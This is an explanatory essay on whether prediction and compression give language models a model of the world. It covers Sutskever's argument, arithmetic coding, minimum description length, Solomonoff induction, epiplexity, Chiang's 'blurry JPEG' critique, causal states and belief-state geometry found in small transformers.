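# Whether prediction and compression give neural networks a model of the world

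## The claim that good prediction requires a model of the world

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly by predicting text. Many researchers hold that a system that predicts text well enough must contain a model of the world the text describes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, made this claim in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind that token. (A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one.) Patel had asked whether a system that learns to imitate people could ever do more than match them. Sutskever answered that prediction is statistics, but that compressing those statistics requires understanding what in the world creates them. He argued that because the text comes from people, who have thoughts,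 feelings and ideas, a good enough predictor could deduce those too. He thought it could then work out how a person wiser than anyone in its data would behave.

Ilya Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the founder of the chip maker NVIDIA. Alan Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) is an edited transcript. The novel has a complicated plot with many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everybody, promises to reveal who committed the crime, and begins, "that person's name is". The task is to predict the next word. Sutskever concluded that as a network gets better at predicting such words, its understanding of the text keeps increasing. Huang suggested that naming the murderer also takes a fair amount of reasoning about the characters and their intentions. Sutskever replied that reasoning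 is not a very well-defined concept, and that in the networks of the time it lagged behind some of their other abilities.

In the same conversation, which NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) summarises, he called text a "projection of the world". He said that the network learns some representation of the process that produced the text, and that the more accurate its predictions, the higher the resolution of that representation. In a later interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

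### What a language model is and how it learns

A neural network is a program that passes data through layers of small processing units. Researchers call these units neurons because they loosely resemble those in the brain, and call the strength of the connection between two units a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody writes the network's rules by hand. When the network makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, and over many repetitions the layers learn to respond to patterns that no programmer specified.

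A network's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, but its internal activity, the numbers its units take on as it processes a text, changes with each input. The weights store whatever the network has learned in general, while any information it has computed about the current text is in the internal activity. If a network has a representation of the plot of one particular novel, we should look for it in the internal activity.

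In next-token prediction, as Zhong explains in his lecture *Pretraining Large Language Models*, the network takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. After "The capital of France is", a good network puts most of the probability on "Paris" and a little on words such as "a" or "not". Log loss is the score for these predictions. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

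where p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the network gave to the token in place t, having seen only the tokens before it. With logarithms in base 2 the unit is the bit. A token to which the network gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, a token at 1/8 costs three bits, and a token that it predicted with certainty costs nothing. Training pushes the average cost down.

In the detective novel example, suppose that the culprit's name is a single token. A reader with ten suspects and no idea who did it gives each name a probability of 1/10, so the loss on the right name is about 3.3 bits. A reader who has nearly solved the case gives the right name a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.15 bits. Solving the mystery therefore lowers the loss on that word by a little over 3 bits. Spread over a novel of 100,000 tokens, this lowers the average loss by about 0.00003 bits per token. Following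 the plot also helps to predict many other words, but the gain from predicting the culprit's name is tiny compared with what a network gains from learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases.

Developers call this first stage pre-training. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines it as learning knowledge about both language and the world by repeatedly predicting tokens in vast amounts of text. The stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues a text the way similar texts on the internet usually continue, and that is often not what a user wants.

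A second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. It includes more training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and an algorithm makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward can come from human preferences. Sutskever told Patel that human judgements are used to train a reward function, which then scores the model's outputs automatically. The reward can also come from checking whether an output is correct, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program runs as intended.

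Sutskever told Huang that the second stage does not teach the network new knowledge and only communicates what its makers want it to be. This description fits the systems of 2023 better than those of today. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use. Sutskever's argument is about prediction alone, so the abilities of current chatbots are poor evidence for or against it.

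### Two meanings of "world model"

Researchers who write about world models usually trace the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, although *What are mental models?* points out that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had described reasoning as experiments on a mental diagram in 1896. Craik wrote in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thought translates an outside process into symbols, derives further symbols from those, and translates the result back. He compared this with Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but combines oscillations in the way that tides do. He defined a model as any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. Models make trials easier, since an engineer can test a bridge in his head without sending a train over it. An organism that carried in its head a "'small-scale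 model' of external reality and of its own possible actions" could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. Craik added that any such model is an analogy and must break down somewhere.

Craik argued that a creature with a model would be able to predict. Sutskever argues the converse, that a system which predicts must have a model. This is harder to show, because there may be ways to predict without one.

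Craik's phrase also joins external reality and possible actions, which the modern debate often treats separately. The board game Othello illustrates the difference. Two players place discs, black on one side and white on the other, on a board of 64 squares. A newly placed disc turns over every enemy disc in a straight line between it and another disc of its own colour. A written record of a game is a list of squares. A network could be trained on thousands of these lists to predict the next square each time, without ever being shown a board.

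Such a network might have a state representation, which is internal activity from which an observer could read off the position (whether each square is empty, black or white). It might also have a transition model, which takes a position and a move and gives the next position. Othello begins with four discs in the middle, two of each colour. Suppose Black opens on d3. The white disc on d4 is now between two black discs, so it turns over, leaving four black discs and one white. A state representation would encode this position. White has three legal replies, c3, c5 and e3, and a transition model would give the board that follows from each before White has played any of them.

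*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) writes the transition as S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t), where S is the state, A the action and t the time. Where chance plays a part, f gives probabilities for the next states. A beginner who has not learned the turning rule can see the position without knowing how a move would change it, while a player who has lost track of the game may know the rule but not the position. Tracking the state and predicting transitions overlap somewhat in practice, since a network that tracks the board from a list of moves must apply the turning rule, in some form, to those moves. But it needs the rule only for moves that somebody made, whereas a transition model also covers moves that nobody made, which planning requires.

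Both meanings are in common use. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding et al., 2024) divides research on world models into work on internal representation and work on predicting the future. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines the term for the state alone and leaves the effects of actions to future work. Li and colleagues say they have seen heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. In reinforcement learning, the term normally includes the transition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) covers both state and transition, but treats understanding the present state as primary and prediction as supporting it.

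In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a finer scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions they can help answer. A look-up table helps only with questions whose answers it contains. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a full simulator can help determine what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier.

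Sutskever did not say which of these he had in mind. Mitchell reads him as claiming the strong kind, an internal model that supports reasoning about causes. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, reject the claim. LeCun reserves the term "world model" for a model used in planning, and Sutton denies that language models have a world model at all. Mitchell also cites a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

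### The steps of the argument

Sutskever's few sentences contain at least five separate claims.

1. Good prediction is good compression. A network with a low log loss on a text could also serve to store that text in few bits.
2. Good compression finds the structure that generated the data. To compress data really well, Sutskever told Huang, "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it".
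3. The network holds that structure internally. Something in its activity corresponds to the structure, and its predictions depend on it. Sutskever's evidence was a small network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to track whether the review was favourable, which Li and colleagues treat as a model of the writer's state of mind.
4. The structure is that of the world and not only of the text. Here Sutskever pointed to colours. Networks that have only ever read text still place red nearer to orange than to blue, because information about what people see leaks slowly into what they write.
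5. The structure can serve action. It helps to choose what to do, as when Sutskever supposes that a network could work out what an exceptionally able person would do.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. For example, the Othello network could be so large that its weights store every game in the training data exactly. Its predictions on those games would be excellent, but it would have compressed nothing if the network's own size is counted. Or it might compress the games well by learning players' habits, such as their favourite openings, without learning the rule for turning over discs.

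Right answers do not show that the structure is inside the network, because a mechanism that contains nothing like a board can also produce them. Li and colleagues describe a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences. The program makes no errors, but they find it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

The list of moves in an Othello game completely determines the position on the board, so inferring the world from the text seems easy there. Ordinary writing is a much less complete and reliable record, because writers leave out what everyone knows, make mistakes and invent things. A network could therefore have an accurate model of what people write about bridges but a poor model of bridges themselves.

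An accurate model also doesn't have to be useful for acting. The Othello network might track every disc without error and still give the move an average player would make, because its training rewarded predicting players' moves, not winning.

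## Why prediction and compression are the same task

A program that predicts data well can also compress it well, and vice versa. This is the first of the five claims in Sutskever's argument, and the safest, because it is a theorem. It concerns lossless compression, in which the receiver recovers the original exactly. Arithmetic coding, a method that Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco developed in the 1970s, links the two tasks.

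### How a predictor becomes a compressor

Arithmetic coding turns a whole message into one number between 0 and 1. Suppose a source produces letters at random, A nine times in ten and B once in ten, and the sender's predictor has the right probabilities. The sender wants to transmit AAB.

1. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities. A gets 0 to 0.9, and B gets 0.9 to 1.
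2. The first letter is A, so the sender keeps 0 to 0.9 and divides it in the same proportions. The second A narrows it to 0 to 0.81.
3. The third letter is B, which has the top tenth of that interval, from 0.729 to 0.81.
4. The sender transmits the shortest string of binary digits that picks out a region wholly inside the final interval. Here it is 11000, which stands for the region from 0.75 to 0.78125.

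The receiver runs the same predictor and retraces the steps. The number 0.75 is below 0.9, so the first letter is A. It is also below 0.81, so the second is A. It is above 0.729, so the third is B.

The final interval is as wide as the product of the three probabilities, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Each extra binary digit halves the region, so reaching a region of width P takes about −log₂ P digits, which here is 3.6. The actual code has five digits because binary regions rarely line up with the interval. This excess stays below two bits for the whole message, whatever its length. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, a symbol with probability p adds −log₂ p bits to the file. The average number of bits per symbol is therefore the log loss.

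In the example, an A takes 0.152 bits and a B takes 3.322 bits, so the average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per symbol. A predictor that gives even odds needs 1 bit for every symbol, which makes its file more than twice as long. Overconfidence also makes the file longer. If a predictor gives A a probability of 0.99, each B takes 6.6 bits and the average rises to 0.677 bits per symbol. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can average less than 0.469 bits per symbol on this source.

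A language model fits the same scheme, except that it computes new probabilities after each token. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that standard language-model training, which lowers log loss, is therefore already training for maximum compression.

A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding the letter "e" to a text makes the compressed file three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given "e" a probability of 1/8. Delétang and colleagues used this rule to generate text with gzip, a common compression program that exploits repeated strings. After a passage about the House of Lords, gzip produced gibberish, while DeepMind's language model Chinchilla continued in fluent English. Both are predictors in the formal sense, but there is no reason to think gzip has a model of the House of Lords. The theorem equates prediction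 and compression scores, but it does not establish what is inside the program that achieves them.

### Counting the length of the model

So far we have assumed that the sender and receiver already have the predictor, so we have counted only the length of the file. By that measure, a predictor that stored the whole message, like the Othello network that stores every game, would shrink the file to nothing. We therefore have to add the predictor's length to the file's.

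The minimum description length principle, also due to Rissanen, adds this cost. Among candidate models H for data x, it picks the one with the smallest total

L(H) − log₂ P(x | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The second term is the residue, the bits needed to describe the data once the receiver has the model. Take 1,000 letters from the source above, 900 of them A, and suppose that stating the figure 0.9 takes ten bits. The model with the right probabilities costs 10 + 469 = 479 bits. Even odds need no description but leave 1,000 bits of residue. A stored copy of the sequence leaves no residue but is itself 1,000 bits long. The right model wins easily. With only ten letters, nine of them A, it costs 10 + 4.7 bits and loses to even odds, which cost 10. The shortest description of a small sample can thus be a false description of its source.

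Kolmogorov complexity extends the idea by allowing any computer program as the description. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short program. Most strings don't have a program much shorter than themselves. Among strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand have one that is at least ten bits shorter. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x.

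No algorithm can compute K for every string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a stronger limit, proved by Gregory Chaitin. Nobody can prove, for any particular string, that its complexity exceeds a certain constant, which is often no more than a few thousand bits. Someone who had the shortest program for a large file could not prove that it was the shortest.

Ray Solomonoff turned the same idea into a method of prediction in 1964. His predictor does not choose a program. It averages the predictions of all possible programs and gives a program q of length ℓ(q) bits the starting weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so that each extra bit halves the weight:

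S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x).

If some program μ describes the true source, then μ is one of the terms in the sum, so S(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ(μ)) μ(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + ℓ(μ).

The left side is the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor, and the first term on the right is the loss of someone who knew the source from the start. The difference never exceeds ℓ(μ) bits, no matter how much data arrives. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, that averages at most 0.001 bits per symbol over a million symbols. Since the expected excess at each step cannot be negative and the total is bounded, the excess must shrink towards zero, and the predictions converge on the true probabilities. The only assumption about the source is that a program can compute its probabilities. But nobody can run the method, because it would have to consult every possible program.

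### Sutskever's theory of unsupervised learning

Sutskever applied this theory to neural networks in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. The Decoder reports that he returned to an idea from 2016 because he could not discuss OpenAI's current work. The talk was about unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. According to the transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, he found its success puzzling. A theorem gives the conditions under which a network that does well in training on labelled examples will also do well on new data from the same distribution. In unsupervised learning, however, a developer trains the network on one objective, such as predicting text, and hopes the training will help with a different one.

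He proposed a thought experiment with two files. X is a large unlabelled dataset, and Y is the data for the target task. A good compressor should compress X and Y together at least as well as it compresses them separately, because it can use patterns in X to shorten Y. Any savings come from structure that the two files share.

Sutskever then asked how much of this benefit a learner might miss, which he called its regret. The Kolmogorov compressor, which replaces a file X with the shortest program that outputs it, has almost no regret. It can simulate any other compressor C by including C's code, so the length of its program, K(X), is at most the length of C's compressed version of X plus the length of C's code, up to a constant. He suggested that training a neural network is a search over small programs, since a network is a kind of circuit and circuits can compute. On this view, larger networks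 come closer to the Kolmogorov compressor.

His evidence was iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which a network learned to predict the next pixel of an image. As its predictions improved, a probe (a simple function trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity) became better at identifying the kind of object in the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the network performed slightly worse than the best unsupervised methods of the time.

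The regret argument is sound, but it establishes less than the claim about hidden structure. Sutskever said that X might be useless for the task, and that low regret means only that nobody could have got more out of it. His step from the ideal compressor to real networks is an analogy, as he admitted with the phrase "if you squint hard enough". *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* takes up a question from the talk about one place where the analogy fails, since the order of the data affects a network in training but not Kolmogorov complexity. Sutskever also conceded that one can explain what GPT models do without mentioning compression, and that his theory does not explain why such simple probes work.

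### A text model compresses images and sound

Delétang and colleagues measured how well language models compress data unlike their training text. They took one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small grey image patches and recorded speech, split the data into 2,048-byte pieces, and passed the bytes to the models as characters. The table below gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better. PNG is a standard lossless format for images and FLAC is one for sound. The small network has 3.2 million weights, and the researchers trained it only on Wikipedia.

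| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Small network, its size counted | 17.7 | 216.5 | 228.9 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion weights) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, its size counted | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

Chinchilla was trained on text, but it compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. (The paper's abstract reports better figures, 43.4% and 16.4%, than its results table.) Its weights stayed fixed, so it must have picked up the regularities of each piece from the bytes it had already seen. It probably did so without knowing much about what pictures show, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and a system that is good at continuing numerical patterns can exploit that. The small network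 lacked this general skill, and encoding images with it doubled their size.

Chinchilla, in the last row, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, far more than it could save by compressing one gigabyte. By the table's figures, it would have to compress about 580 gigabytes of similar text before its advantage over gzip offset its own size. The small network still beats gzip on Wikipedia when its size is counted, though the test included its training text.

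But sending all the weights is an inefficient way to describe a network. In prequential coding, the sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of data using the network's poor predictions, both sides train on that piece, and the sender encodes the next piece using slightly better predictions. The receiver ends up with the same trained network without being sent any weights. The total message length is the length of a short training program plus the losses along the way. By this measure, a huge network can compress its training data well if its loss falls early enough in training. Delétang and colleagues mention the method but found that it took too much computation to run on their models. Finzi and colleagues likewise argue that the size of the stored weights can greatly overstate the information in them. So the figure of 14,000% does not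 show that large language models have merely memorised their data.

Later work has weakened the result for sound. Delétang and colleagues had cut each sound sample from two bytes to one, far below CD quality. Llama 2, a text model from Meta, then reduced the speech recordings to 23.1% of their size and easily beat FLAC. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) tested Llama 2 on recordings from the same speech collection with both bytes kept. Llama 2 shrank them by a factor of 1.64, while FLAC shrank them by a factor of 1.74. FLAC also beat Llama 2 on nearly every other dataset in the paper.

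Networks that Long and colleagues trained on sound did better. On average they beat FLAC by 217% at one byte per sample and by 18% at two, but did 9% worse at three. Better prediction doesn't help compress noise, and the researchers suggest that much of the extra detail at three bytes is inaudible noise that FLAC may already handle almost perfectly.

Images present different obstacles. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *LUMI* that one language model may treat a brightness value as a single token while another splits it into several digits, and that a flat list of values doesn't show which pixels lie above one another. They keep the language model fixed and train small modules around it, which feed in pixel values with their positions and turn the output into probabilities for the 256 possible values. They report competitive compression with three families of language models. This suggests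 that a good part of what a language model learns from text is general skill with sequences, though people still have to add the basic layout of an image.

### From a short description to the true cause

Sutskever's second claim was that good compression finds the structure that generated the data. Solomonoff's theorem is the best support for this, but it shows only that the predictions converge. The mixture of programs never narrows to one explanation. Suppose that one program prints alternating zeros and ones forever, and another does the same for a million symbols and then prints only zeros. If the second is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight, and that ratio is the same after a million symbols because both have predicted perfectly. The next symbols will separate these two, but some programs can't be separated because they always make the same predictions.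 For example, one program might compute the positions of the planets around the Sun and then convert them to directions in our sky, while another computes the same directions from an Earth-centred scheme. No observation of the sky could favour either, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths. It is enough for prediction to know which pasts lead to the same probabilities for the future. Researchers call each class of such pasts a causal state.

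The shortest program that outputs a file can also differ from the process that produced the file. If a clerk copies a million digits of π out of a book, the shortest program for the file computes π, and nobody could tell from the digits that a clerk had copied them. A compressor that finds this program has found something true and important about the file, but not how the file was produced.

Sometimes data has a short generator that no feasible learner can find. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence of binary digits. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the output of some of these generators from coin flips. A million such digits might come from a 256-bit seed and a program of a few thousand bits, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. If the cryptographers are right, a learner without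 the seed still needs almost a full bit to encode each digit, even after any realistic amount of training.

Finzi and colleagues built a measure of structure around this limit, which they call epiplexity. They take the two-part code of minimum description length and admit only programs that run within a time T. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the expected length of the residue for data X. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*, and the residue is its time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to a learner with that much time. They prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

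They also tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, had to predict the row after 48 steps. They quickly reached the best possible loss under rule 15, kept improving as training went on under rule 54, and made no progress under rule 30. All three rules are equally short, so the length of the true generator does little to predict what a network will learn from its output.

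Rule 54 partly supports Sutskever's picture and partly contradicts it. Its rows contain patterns that travel and collide, so a network can predict a distant row approximately by learning how these patterns behave. With limited computation, networks that predicted the final row directly gave the shorter total description, and they grew more complex as they presumably learned more patterns. Past a certain amount of computation, networks that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly gave a much shorter description. Finzi and colleagues think it likely that these networks had learned the simple rule itself. More computation therefore seems to have led to the true generator, but until that point the networks that compressed better had a useful model at a coarser level, as a chemist can predict reactions without solving the equations for every electron.

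Finzi and colleagues observe that a detective novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, whereas a predictor must reason backwards from the clues to the murderer. They imitated this situation by hiding part of the input to a simple process and training networks to predict its output. The networks learned to infer the hidden part, which the process never had to do. This supports Sutskever's point that prediction can force a system to make inferences. It also means that a good predictor need not copy the process that produced the data, and can be more complicated than it.

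A network can have a higher loss and still learn more structure. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on chess games with the moves before the final position, and others with the final position first. Putting the position first gave a higher loss but a higher epiplexity, because working back from the position to the moves is harder. After further training, the networks trained with the position first were as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side had the advantage.

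Among the kinds of data compared, ordinary web text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small photographs had the least. Over 99% of the information in the photographs looked random to the networks. These differences may help explain why training on text has produced broader abilities than training on images. Epiplexity measures how much structure a network has absorbed, not whether that structure is useful, so a high value does not guarantee success on any particular new task.

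### Ted Chiang's blurry JPEG

The best-known sceptical argument from compression is in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), a *New Yorker* essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. JPEG is a lossy image format, which saves space by discarding detail. Chiang compared ChatGPT to Xerox photocopiers whose lossy compression produced numbers that were "readable but incorrect". The copies looked sharp, so readers had no reason to suspect an error. He thought the false statements that chatbots present as fact were also errors of reconstruction, hidden by fluent prose.

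A language model used with arithmetic coding is lossless, because the code carries the residue that the model failed to predict. Someone who chats with the model doesn't have that residue, so Chiang was right to call the chat model lossy. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) instead compares training to making orange juice concentrate. Training removes the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from juice, and generating text adds fresh randomness back. This comparison fits the two-part code better than a blurred picture does. It works well for wording, where one phrase may be as good as another. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) similarly argues that text usually has no single correct version. But to a compressor the year of an obscure treaty is also close to random, since little else in the text predicts it. If the weights have not stored the year, the fresh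 randomness produces a plausible but wrong one.

Chiang agreed that compression and understanding are related. He imagined a file with a million worked sums, and argued that the best way to compress it would be to discover the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could usually add two-digit numbers but got most five-digit sums wrong. He concluded that it had not discovered those principles, although its training text must have explained them many times.

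This no longer describes chatbots well, since current systems solve problems far harder than five-digit addition, but it holds up better as an argument about prediction. Today's systems rely heavily on post-training and can write out intermediate steps or run a calculator, so their correct sums don't show that they learned arithmetic from prediction alone. GPT-3's wrong sums were weak evidence that prediction can't teach arithmetic, because adding long numbers means carrying digits from column to column, and GPT-3 usually had to give the answer at once. Similarly, in the experiment with rule 54, only the networks that worked through the intermediate steps appear to have found the exact rule.

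## What the best possible predictor must keep track of

Solomonoff's theorem establishes how well an ideal predictor performs, but not what information it must keep. Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, addresses that question. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced it in 1989, and *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) traces it to methods for identifying chaos in turbulent fluids. The theory's main theorem, which is the strongest rigorous form of Sutskever's argument, shows that any optimal predictor must distinguish between certain pasts, however it works inside.

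### Causal states

Suppose a source produces 0s and 1s. The symbol after a 0 is always 1, and the symbol after a 1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A typical stretch is 1101011101. Half of the 1s lead to a 0, and every 0 comes after a 1, so 1s are twice as common as 0s.

A predictor that uses only these frequencies always gives 1 a probability of 2/3, so its log loss averages 0.918 bits per symbol. A predictor that also uses the last symbol does better. Its loss is zero after a 0, because the next symbol is always 1, and one bit after a 1. Two-thirds of all symbols come after a 1, so its loss averages 0.667 bits per symbol.

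Looking further back doesn't help. All pasts that end in 0 give the same probabilities for the whole future, and so do all pasts that end in 1. These two classes are the causal states of the source. In general, two pasts a and b belong to the same causal state if

P(future | a) = P(future | b) for every possible future.

The name "causal states" is misleading. In *Computational Mechanics* (1999), which contains the main proofs, Shalizi and Crutchfield concede that causality enters the theory "only in an extremely weak sense", meaning that one kind of event regularly follows another. According to *Causal blankets* (2020), causal states are guaranteed to show what would have happened under other conditions only if the observer sees the entire system, and otherwise they are just the states that predict best.

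### Why the best predictors must keep them apart

*An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* points out that every method of prediction sorts pasts into classes, because it treats some pasts alike and others differently. The table compares four ways to sort the pasts of the two-state source. Memory here means the average number of bits needed to record the current class.

| What the predictor keeps | Classes | Memory (bits) | Loss (bits per symbol) |
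|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.918 |
| The last symbol | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 |
| The last two symbols | 3 | 1.585 | 0.667 |
| The whole past | No limit | No limit | 0.667 |

Keeping the last symbol gives the lowest possible loss for the least memory. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states do this in general. No other grouping of pasts predicts better, and any grouping that predicts equally well can only subdivide the causal states, except on pasts that have zero probability.

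If a class contains pasts from two causal states, the predictor has to make one prediction for all of them, and the best it can do is average the predictions that suit each state. The proof relies on the fact that an average of different probabilities is always more uncertain than the separate probabilities are on average. In the example, one state always produces a 1 and the other produces a 1 with probability 1/2. Weighted by how often each state occurs, the average probability is 2/3. Encoding with that prediction takes 0.918 bits per symbol, compared with 0.667 when the states are kept apart, so merging them adds 0.251 bits per symbol. A predictor that uses the fewest possible bits for futures of every length cannot have merged any states, so each of its classes must lie inside a single causal state.

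Anyone who knew an optimal predictor's current class could therefore work out the causal state. In this minimal sense, every optimal predictor represents the state. The theory also includes a rule for updating the state, since the current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. This rule resembles a transition model, but its input is a symbol the observer sees rather than an action someone chooses. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the mathematics to agents that act as well as observe.

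### Predicting more than the next symbol

The theorem concerns predicting the whole future, whereas language models train on predicting the next token. This example shows why the rest of the future still matters. A source repeats a pattern of three symbols: a 0, then a 1, then a random symbol equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two observers start watching at unknown points in the pattern.

Two observers watch a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random symbol, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One observer sees 01, which only the fixed part of the pattern can produce, so the random symbol comes next. The other sees 10. Either the 0 was the random symbol and the pattern is about to restart with another 0, or the 1 was the random symbol and the next symbol is a 1. These two cases are equally likely, so both observers give the next symbol a probability of 1/2 of being 0. But the symbol after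 that is certain to be 0 for the observer who saw 01, and has a probability of 1/4 of being 0 for the observer who saw 10. A predictor that treated the two pasts as the same would therefore predict the symbol after next less accurately, even though its predictions of the next symbol would be just as good.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses this reasoning to explain why next-token training should teach a network about the distant future. The reasoning applies directly to recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from one symbol to the next and lose whatever the summary omits. A transformer can look back at the earlier text at every step, so it could ignore a distinction now and compute it later. Shai and colleagues therefore call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a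 hypothesis to test.

What the two observers lack is the position in the pattern, which the data never states. Researchers describe such a source as a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. An ideal observer keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far. When a symbol x arrives, the belief state η changes to

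η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where the table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. Dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾1, the total probability of seeing x, makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

In the three-symbol pattern, an observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each position. If the first symbol is 0, the fixed 0 was certain to produce it, the fixed 1 could not have, and the random symbol had an even chance. Multiplying these probabilities by the starting beliefs gives weights of 1/3, 0 and 1/6, so the observer now assigns probability 2/3 to a 1 coming next and 1/3 to the pattern restarting. After at most three symbols, the observer knows the position for certain. Before then, the observer can be in any of four uncertain belief states, depending on which symbols have appeared. With the three certain states, that makes seven belief states for a source with three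 hidden states, so here too the predictor is more complicated than the source.

Two pasts that lead to the same belief state give the same probabilities for the whole future, so the belief state is always enough for optimal prediction. According to *Beliefs in feedback*, belief states and causal states correspond exactly unless the description of the source contains redundant hidden states.

### A fractal inside a small transformer

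Shai and colleagues quote Sutskever's remark about "the underlying reality" and describe the intuition as natural but not formal. They used belief states to make it precise enough to test. They trained small transformers on data generated by hidden Markov models and looked for the belief states in the networks' activity.

The main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An observer can guess the state from recent letters but can never be sure of it.

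Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Seeing an A squeezes the triangle into a smaller region near the A corner, and each of the other letters squeezes it toward its own corner. Repeating these squeezes in every possible order produces a fractal, a shape whose parts resemble the whole. The theory therefore predicts a pattern so intricate and specific that it would be unlikely to appear in a network by accident.

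The network had four layers, each of which read from and added to the residual stream, a running list of 64 numbers at each position. For every possible input, the researchers recorded these numbers, a, and calculated the correct belief state, b. They then fitted one linear map, b ≈ Wa + c, to all the inputs. The map defined a plane within the 64 dimensions, and on that plane the network's activity formed the predicted fractal.

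A flexible enough fit can find patterns that aren't there, so they ran several controls. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually as the loss fell. When they fitted the map to 20% of the data, it also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states, so that each input had the wrong one, the fit collapsed to a point in the centre of the triangle.

However, Mess3 has a weakness as a test, because the fractal could come from next-letter predictions alone. The chance that the next letter is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × (the belief that the state is A), by the probabilities above. Anyone who knows the correct next-letter probabilities can therefore calculate the belief state, and a network must have those probabilities in some form to output them.

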